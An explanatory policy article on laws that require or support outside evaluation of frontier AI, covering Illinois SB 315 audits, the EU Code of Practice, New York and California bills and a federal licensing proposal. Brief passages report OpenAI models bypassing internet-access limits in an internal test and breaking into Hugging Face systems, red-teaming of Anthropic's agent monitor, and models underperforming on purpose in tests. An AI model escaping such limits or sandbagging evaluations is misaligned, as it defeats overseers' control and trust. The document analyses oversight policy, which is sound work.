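# Laws and policies to strengthen independent evaluation of AI systems

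## What independent evaluation of AI means and why laws now address it

In an independent evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the evaluators choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and can report them without undue influence from the developer, the company that trained the model. Most of the current debate concerns large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. Evaluators check whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it gives deceptive answers, or whether the developer keeps its published safety promises. Developers run many of these checks themselves. Outsiders can usually run the deeper ones only if the developer gives them access. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have begun to write rules about outside evaluation.

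### Kinds of evaluation and evaluator

The terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" have no settled definitions in this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. It uses "verification" only for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

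Testing a model is the narrowest of these jobs. The evaluator gives the model tasks and scores the results. For example, the evaluator might count how often the model refuses dangerous requests or test whether it can break into a simulated computer network. The results apply only to the version and tasks tested, and developers change their systems often.

A company audit goes beyond testing the model to examine security, staff, records and how managers decide to release a product. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider scope because a model can do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer has used it. A model might pass every test while nobody at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring software, a failure that only a company audit would catch.

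Certifiers check a product against published requirements and let the seller display a mark, as Underwriters Laboratories has long done for consumer goods in the United States. Companies pay for the mark because buyers avoid goods without it. This arrangement suits general-purpose AI poorly because one model serves thousands of purposes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need an outside check. The paper proposes tying every finding to a particular version and use of a model, and requiring a new review when either changes.

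*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, classifies evaluators by their ties to the developer. First parties are the developer's own staff, second parties are its contractors, and third parties have no commercial or contractual tie to it. According to the report, third parties are independent, and also more numerous and varied than any company team can be. Statutes and most papers use "third party" more loosely, to mean any separate organisation, paid or unpaid. Illinois, for instance, will let developers pay the "third party" that audits them, which looks more like a second party under the California report's definitions.

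### Three conditions of independence

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that an independent evaluator must meet all three of these conditions: freedom to exercise judgement and publish its findings, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep assessing over time. An evaluator can therefore be a separate organisation and still not be independent.

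A testing firm can have its own computers, a five-year contract, full access to a developer's newest model and permission to run any test it likes, yet still lack the freedom to judge and publish. Suppose its staff discover that simple rewording defeats the model's safeguards, but the contract gives the developer approval over the published text. The final report might mention only that the safeguards did well on the agreed tests.

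A national institute may have permanent staff, a secure budget and a legal right to publish whatever it finds, but still lack the practical ability to run and repeat tests. Suppose it designs a test of whether a model will write convincing scam messages in the national language. It has no means of running the model, so a partner abroad runs the test and sends back a table of scores. If one score looks wrong, the institute can publish its doubts, but it cannot reword the test and try again.

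In a final example, a university group buys its own access to a model, tests it as it sees fit and publishes a report of a serious flaw in March. In June the developer announces that a new version has fixed the problem. The group's work lacks only continuity. Its grant ended in May and its members have taken other jobs, so nobody checks the developer's claim.

The institute and the university group have real counterparts. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any model. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which was the language Kenya had worked on. National income does not fully explain the division of labour, because as far as the documents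 show, Canada did not run a model in any of the network's published exercises either. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, all of which relied on time-limited resources. One benchmark depended on computing credits from five short-term sources.

Among those African projects, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the computers, funding and model access needed to run it had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The sample is also small, with only twelve projects. Still, the cases show that a right to publish does little for an evaluator who cannot run the test.

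### Why outsiders depend on the developer

AI developers have a basic conflict of interest because they decide whether their own products are safe enough to release while competing on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Users, business customers, insurers and the wider public bear much of the risk if a developer's judgement is wrong, but they have little means of examining that judgement.

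Outside evaluation could separate the judgement of an AI system from the developer's commercial interest, but the developer holds the model and the records and so sets the terms of access. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs but could not see the model's internal workings. Developers grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Kalkar and colleagues add that some developers have reportedly demanded results on extremely short deadlines.

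Developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, so researchers who probe a model for flaws without a contract risk a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows set rules.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders deep access, which can expose trade secrets and details of a model's safeguards that would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method or supply expertise the company lacks. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States, invited by developers, found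 safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then dealt with before release. Governments say they want more such work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption. Few people now dispute that outsiders should test these systems, but there is still disagreement over who decides when they test and how much access they get.

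Events in 2026 sharpened that dispute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, so they saw little of how developers use their own models internally. Then OpenAI models bypassed limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. An earlier pilot at Anthropic had gone better. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A single pilot proves little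 about what routine inspection would find, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found those weaknesses through a public interface. Both OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much the outside researchers could see.

Before Illinois enacted a requirement for yearly outside audits in July 2026, legislators had relied mainly on disclosure. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says developers assess and report on their own risks under the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, and it describes the Illinois requirement as a move from transparency to verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois was the first state to require such audits. One state is weak evidence of a general shift, and California's legislators had cut an audit requirement from their own bill a year earlier.

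### Who the laws cover

US legislators have mostly used two numbers to decide which companies a law on advanced AI covers. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25.

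A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them would need nearly four months, and would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in under two weeks. The tenfold gap between the thresholds affects how many models each one covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 at about 30 in April 2025, compared with 2 above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81, with wide margins on both.

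Compute is used as a proxy for danger because models have been observed to become more capable as developers train them with more computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the resulting test "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Compute is convenient mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so knows early which duties will apply. Test results are available only after the model exists, and evidence of harm comes later still. Data centre operators may also be able to check a developer's compute figure. In their own safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Brundage and colleagues also prefer to define the frontier by capability, but they grant that a proxy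 is easier to administer and more predictable for the companies that must comply.

Compute thresholds have well-known weaknesses. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and developers increasingly use compute when a model is answering a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter, used alongside other measures. Under the EU's act, regulators may also consider test results or the number of users, and a scientific panel can flag a risky model below the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses a narrower gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer gains nothing by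 stopping just short of 10^26 and improving the model afterwards.

The three state laws also use a revenue threshold. They define a "large frontier developer" as one that has passed the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. These companies have the heaviest duties, and smaller frontier developers have lighter ones. The revenue test spares young firms duties they might not be able to meet, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train a model far above 10^26 and avoid the heavier rules. The California working group had warned against ordinary measures of company size for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025),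 an analysis written for legislators, lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that rules focused on the largest developers and the worst catastrophes neglect the everyday harms that arise when employers and public agencies use AI. They describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its automated system, could not give the state's own auditors credible and complete records. A law based on a compute threshold would not have covered that system. But a law that covered every such use would need far more evaluators than exist, which is a fair argument for starting with a few companies.

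### Five approaches and what divides them

Governments can require developers to hire an outside auditor, as Illinois will from 2028. They can license or register evaluators to vouch for their competence, whether or not developers have to hire them. Public authorities can test the models with their own staff. Legislators can require developers to disclose what they know about risks, and protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits when they investigate those risks. Or governments can wait for voluntary commitments and technical standards to mature before acting. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators employee-like access.

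A state can combine these approaches, and some do. Supporters disagree about who should choose and pay the evaluator, since an auditor whose client is the developer still has a conflict of interest. They also disagree about how much an evaluator may see and who makes the final decision about what is published. Some think regulation should wait because there is no settled standard for judging a model or a company, while others see that as a reason to begin. People also dispute what the penalties should be and whether a developer that passed its audit may rely on the result in court after an accident.

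## The case for requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator

Supporters of compulsory audits point out that when a developer publishes its safety policy and summarises its test results, readers still have to trust it about the underlying facts. Brundage and colleagues argue that more disclosure can't solve this problem, because many of the relevant facts are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. They want a qualified outsider to examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for a limited audit of this kind every year.

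### Confidential facts and self-checking

Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. To check the claim, an outsider would need the test questions, the model's answers and the developer's analysis of how an attacker might bypass the safeguards. Publishing this material would help the attacker, and developers already withhold some of their work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason. An auditor could read it at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement and then tell the public whether the evidence supports the claim, much as financial auditors do with company accounts.

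Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less useful over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where the public cannot try them. Products that combine several models will be harder to judge from their final answers. A model might also perform badly on purpose during a test, and an evaluator who saw only the score could miss it.

The argument against letting companies check themselves draws on other industries. The United States made approval of new drugs compulsory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, industry leaders themselves campaigned for the federal law of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not succeed commercially without safety standards. In the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, according to Brundage and colleagues, too much of the certification was left to the manufacturer and commercial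 pressure overrode safety concerns. They hope AI can have serious outside checks before a comparable disaster.

These examples support outside checking in general better than they support private audits. Public regulators approve drugs and certify aircraft, and they can keep a product off the market. Financial auditing is the closest precedent for an auditor hired by the company, but the paper also lists failures there, including Enron and Wirecard. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could win business under a mandate. The argument shouldn't be rejected because of this, but the mandate's design needs close scrutiny.

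The paper's case for using private rather than government auditors is that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and that a state that did all the auditing would hold a great deal of power over the technology. Public authorities would still set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent work.

### Why make it compulsory

Some developers already invite outside reviewers. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI had outsiders review its safety work before it released the gpt-oss models. Supporters of a mandate doubt that voluntary review is enough. Audits cost money, and if they are optional, careless developers can skip them and still make the same safety claims as careful developers who pay for them. Customers who cannot tell the difference have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's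 product.

An accident at a careless company can also hurt its competitors. Brundage and colleagues point to the Three Mile Island accident, which set back the whole nuclear industry, and to the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust spread from one producer to another. Market pressure has little effect on a developer with few or no customers. They give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not made releasing products a priority.

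If every large developer had an audit, a hospital or an insurer could rely on a shared assessment instead of investigating each model itself. Auditors who visited several companies could also spot weaknesses they share and pass on good practice. Both benefits shrink if only the most safety-minded companies take part.

Brundage and colleagues accept that a mandate might burden developers without a matching gain in safety. They suggest that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy for uses such as health and defence. Purchasing rules would miss developers that don't sell to governments, so they also support a wider legal requirement, but leave its design open. However, current laws contain few substantive safety standards. They mostly require a developer to have a safety policy, so an auditor can check little except whether the developer follows it, and Illinois legislators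 built their audit around that check.

### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois state representative Daniel Didech proposed a yearly outside audit in February 2025, in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The bill would have had a "reputable third-party auditor" report on whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. Didech later became the lead House sponsor of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

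The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, those above both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. From January 1, 2027, they must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The agency must publish a list of the filers. A year before the audit duty begins, the public should therefore know which companies it will cover.

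Sources differ on what is audited. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* mentions inspections of AI systems. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) instead describe a yearly audit of the developer's compliance.

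The compliance reading is correct. The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" means Section 10, not the whole act. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer has met these duties:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
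- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
- explain and justify what it redacts from published documents.

The required audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections. There is some overlap, since the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to serious incidents.

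Section 10 doesn't require the auditor to test a model. The audit covers testing indirectly, through the developer's framework, which must describe how the developer looks for dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers and protects its models from theft. If a developer commits in its framework to testing for hacking ability before every release, the auditor should look for evidence that it ran those tests. A developer that commits to much less will have an easier audit. The law specifies which subjects a framework must address but lets the developer set its own thresholds for danger.

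The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe any material deviations, give the reasons for them, and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor has to list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and the kinds of information they used. The lead auditor must sign the report. These requirements would let a reader judge how thorough the audit was, if the developer's redactions leave enough of the report to read.

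### From qualification to publication

Suppose a company has trained a model above the compute threshold and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028. The law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the company becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029. It must have a published framework from that day. The audit duty starts 90 days later, on April 1.

The company must then "annually retain" an auditor, but the act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit or specify whether "annually" refers to calendar years or to twelve-month periods from April 1. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the agency and the state attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus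 five years.

In this example, the public sees the first report ten months after the company qualified. A slower auditor could take until the following spring, and the 30-day period would still start only when the report was delivered. A yearly report might therefore describe conduct well over a year old, which is a long time for companies that release several models a year. The duty will apply to developers that already exceed both thresholds starting January 1, 2028, so there are no Illinois audits yet to show how long the work takes.

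If the report shows that the company skipped a security test it had promised in its framework, no penalty follows automatically. The attorney general would have to sue the company for failing to follow its framework, and could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if a company has no audit done or fails to publish the report. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. It is a far smaller share for the best-known developers, who may care more about the embarrassment of a bad report than about the fine.

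Only the attorney general can enforce these penalties, and the act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. It also sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work. Illinois has thus adopted the private auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose, but not the public body that would supervise the auditors.

### The European duty to use outside testers

In the European Union, developers can sign up to a different duty, under which outsiders test the model itself. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The code's drafters assumed that those rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

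Developers that sign the Code commit to having both their own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators test a model. The tests concern systemic risks, of which the Code names four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. These evaluators would run their own tests, whereas an Illinois auditor could confirm that a developer had carried out the tests it promised.

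The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that an early draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft also named the Commission's AI Office as a possible tester. The final version does not give the AI Office that role, and it excuses a developer from outside testing in two situations.

Under the Code, a developer can skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models.

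The company then compares the two models and judges for itself whether the new one meets three conditions. First, it must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmark tests, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

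Comparing benchmark scores is a sensible way to avoid repeating work on a cheap variant of a model. A new flagship model should normally fail the comparison because its scores will be higher. But the developer picks the benchmarks, and a poor choice could leave an improvement undetected in the skill that makes a model dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's edition specifies that the benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk in question, while a PDF copy of the European Commission's text requires only "relevant" benchmarks.

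A developer may also go ahead without outside testers if it searches early and fails to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. This exception can apply to any model, however capable. The developer still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, though it must take the extra uncertainty into account. The clause sets no minimum pay for evaluators, so a developer could qualify for the exception because its offer was too low to attract anyone qualified.

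The two exceptions can also work together. If a developer searches for outside testers and fails to find any, it can complete the Code's risk assessment without them, and that model can then become the reference for a later model of similar ability. In theory, the developer could release both without any external test. This would happen only if the company acted in bad faith or evaluators were very scarce, but scarcity is a real possibility.

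It is hard to know how often signatories have relied on either exception. A developer that treats a model as similarly safe is also free not to publish a summary of its risk report on that model, so outsiders may never learn of the decision. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the industry in December 2025, five months after the Code's publication, and found that outside testing was still voluntary in practice and concentrated among a few developers. Most of it covered a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without having evaluators test them again. Some developers used outside evaluators but did not name them. The survey did not measure compliance with the Code, but it gives little reason to think that external testing had become routine.

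### Who is qualified to be the auditor

On May 13, 2026, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained in committee that he saw nothing in Senate Bill 315 "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", as Capitol News Illinois reported. He was right about the text then before the committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, required only that the third party follow "best practices", with no test of competence or rule against conflicts of interest.

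The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) followed on May 19 and replaced the bill's text. Auditors must now have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The amendment also added limits on financial ties between the auditor and the developer.

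The committee's record, the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026), lists Curran among the 13 members who voted for the new text, with none against. That vote alone is weak evidence that the changes satisfied him, because the committee had also approved the May 11 version 13 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). His later decision to co-sponsor the bill is better evidence. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

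Some of the changes helped developers. The May 11 version would have started audits in 2027 and required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance". The replacement delayed the start to 2028 and required the auditor to report only material deviations. Anthropic, which testified for the bill along with OpenAI, was among those that requested or recommended amendments, according to the newspaper group CNHI. But the replacement also made the audit harder to avoid. Developers may satisfy the Illinois act by following an equivalent federal law, but under the new wording that law must require comparable independent audits.

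After a competence requirement for auditors was added to the bill, opponents objected that hardly anyone could meet it. In *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315*, Tyler Fields (2026) of NetChoice, a technology trade association, called the audit clause a mandate for "nonexistent infrastructure" and argued that neither developers nor the auditing profession could meet the 2028 start date. TechNet, another industry group, told the committee that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification.

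Fields has some support from Brundage and colleagues, who say that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. But their definition is much more demanding than the Illinois audit. Checking a company's records against its published policy is ordinary work for compliance auditors, who could hire technical specialists for the parts they do not understand. The paper recommends such partnerships between large professional firms and AI evaluators, and the Illinois wording on "contracting with" experts allows them. Because only a few companies need audits, the 2028 deadline looks difficult but not impossible to meet. Unlike the European Code, the Illinois law has no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor.

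TechNet's complaint is harder to answer. No Illinois official has to approve an auditor in advance, so the developer initially decides who is competent. The attorney general could later argue in court that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires, but by then the report would already be public.

Cost was another objection. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told the committee that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts such firms for now. Kudon replied that this amount would seem modest as the industry grew. That is a fair argument for revisiting the threshold, but a weak one against auditing the companies above it today.

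### The New York bills

New York legislators have proposed a similar duty with more control over the auditors. Their proposal would add yearly outside verification to the state's existing disclosure law. Senator Gounardes introduced S10373 on May 15, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology (New York State Senate, 2026). The Assembly received an identical bill, A11636, on July 29 and sent it to the Committee on Science and Technology (New York State Assembly, 2026).

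The verifier would report on whether a large frontier developer had followed its own framework, as in Illinois, and would also have to identify where the framework was too vague to check properly. That would make it riskier for a developer to protect itself with vague promises, although the bills would not require the developer to make them more precise. The verifier would also examine whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials conflicted with the findings.

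The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and the developer would have to link to it within 15 days after that. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. The maximum penalties would match those in Illinois.

Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. The state office that administers the law would have until July 1, 2028, to write rules for accrediting verifiers, covering their technical expertise, their handling of conflicts of interest and the grounds for losing accreditation. From January 1, 2029, developers could hire only accredited verifiers.

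## The case for licensing or registering evaluators

A legal duty to hire an auditor does little good if the auditor can be unqualified or too close to the developer. In Illinois, no official checks an auditor's competence before the audit, and the New York bills would not require accreditation until 2029. Supporters of licensing want a public authority to decide who may do this work and to remove those who do it badly. In September 2026, California enacted a compulsory registry of AI auditors and a voluntary state designation for evaluators. A bill in Congress would go further by licensing the organisations that assess the largest developers.

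### Why not leave the choice to developers

A developer that has to buy an audit has reason to prefer an auditor who is cheap, quick and unlikely to find fault, and an auditor with few possible clients has reason to oblige. Readers of an audit report can't easily tell whether the audit was careful, because much of the evidence is confidential.

The risk of losing their reputation gives auditors a reason to be honest, but it may not be enough without state oversight. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it approved Enron's accounts. That risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and Enron's investors had already lost their money by the time the firm collapsed. Andersen's accountants also held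 state licences, which suggests that licensing alone is not enough either.

Some evidence suggests that the market for AI assurance, the broader business of checking whether AI can be trusted, doesn't weed out poor work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of the services on sale as unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. That figure is about tools rather than audits of frontier developers, but customers choosing an auditor have the same difficulty judging quality.

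A state that wants to screen evaluators must first decide what evaluators need to know. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that the job takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each it takes and who should certify or accredit the people and firms that do it.

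### Registries, designations, licences and accreditation

Legislators use several terms for official approval, which differ in how much the state checks a firm beforehand and what the firm loses if the approval ends.

To join a registry, the firm sends in its details and its name appears on a public list. Officials may check that the details are complete, but they don't usually judge the firm's skill. They can remove the firm for misconduct, but it can keep working unless the law bars unregistered firms from doing so.

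To get a designation, the engineers would have to show that the firm meets published criteria. A firm that is rejected or later loses its designation can still sell audits without it.

A firm needs a licence to do the work at all. The state examines the firm before granting the licence, and the firm must stop if the state revokes it.

Accreditation is a technical assessment of an organisation by a specialist body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to the UK government, it confirms that an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. It has legal force only where a law requires it, as the New York bills would. Groves and colleagues distinguish it from certification, which recognises the competence of individuals. The three engineers might each hold a certificate, but their firm could still fail accreditation if it had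 no procedure for handling conflicts of interest.

### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, the application requirements, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It sets no date for the first designation, so California may not have any IVOs until well into 2028 or later.

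An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the organisation can assess risks and explain its metrics, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether the company it assesses controls it.

The agency's suspension procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. They must also cover cybersecurity lapses, which is sensible because an evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target for thieves.

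The act expressly provides that no developer has to use an IVO and that the state's published criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system. Developers might hire one anyway to reassure customers, or because a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence. The law establishes a way to recognise evaluators but does not require any evaluation. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says less accurately that the law establishes independent evaluations of AI, though it also calls the framework voluntary.

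Earlier versions of the bill were much more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of its successive texts, shows that the attorney general would originally have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Those bodies would have certified AI models, withdrawn certificates from models that fell short, and given certified developers some protection in court. A later version instead created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Legislators removed the commission on August 24, 2026, along with its task of writing minimum safety standards.

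AB 1405 creates a registry, which must open by January 1, 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what an auditor must submit:

- its name, its contact details and a description of its services in at most 500 words;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it follows and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

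An auditor with no certifications can leave that part of the registration blank, and the act does not require an examination or minimum experience. But from the same date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The registry therefore does very little to screen auditors when they register, but removal from it would have the same effect as losing a licence.

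Registered auditors must also follow rules of conduct. They may not audit their own earlier work or take on a client in which they have a compromising interest. They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The audit team must collectively have the skills the audit needs. An early version of the act would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final act bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could take one as soon as the audit ends.

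The act treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. This arrangement brings a large, experienced profession into the market quickly. But the Board's expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge whether an accountant understood a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities.

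AB 1405 prohibits unregistered firms from conducting covered audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition's description of the bill as prohibiting them from conducting "an AI audit" is too broad. A firm that checks whether a developer followed the frontier AI framework required by California law would probably have to register, but a university group that tests a chatbot for bias and publishes the scores probably would not. It is less clear whether an auditor hired for the Illinois audit would need a California registration, because the act refers to "state law" without specifying which state.

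### The federal FRONTIER bill

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which proposes a federal licensing scheme. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill, which would also pre-empt some state law, has two levels of outside review. "Large" frontier developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and their auditors would not need a licence. "Very large" frontier developers would need that audit and a continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. A developer counts as very large if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. The corresponding thresholds for a large developer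 are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, one that spent $10 billion but earned little would not need an IVO.

An IVO's review would cover more than a compliance audit. Suppose a developer's framework promises one week of testing for hacking ability before each release. A compliance auditor would check that the developer did this testing. An IVO would also have to judge whether a week was enough to keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable" level.

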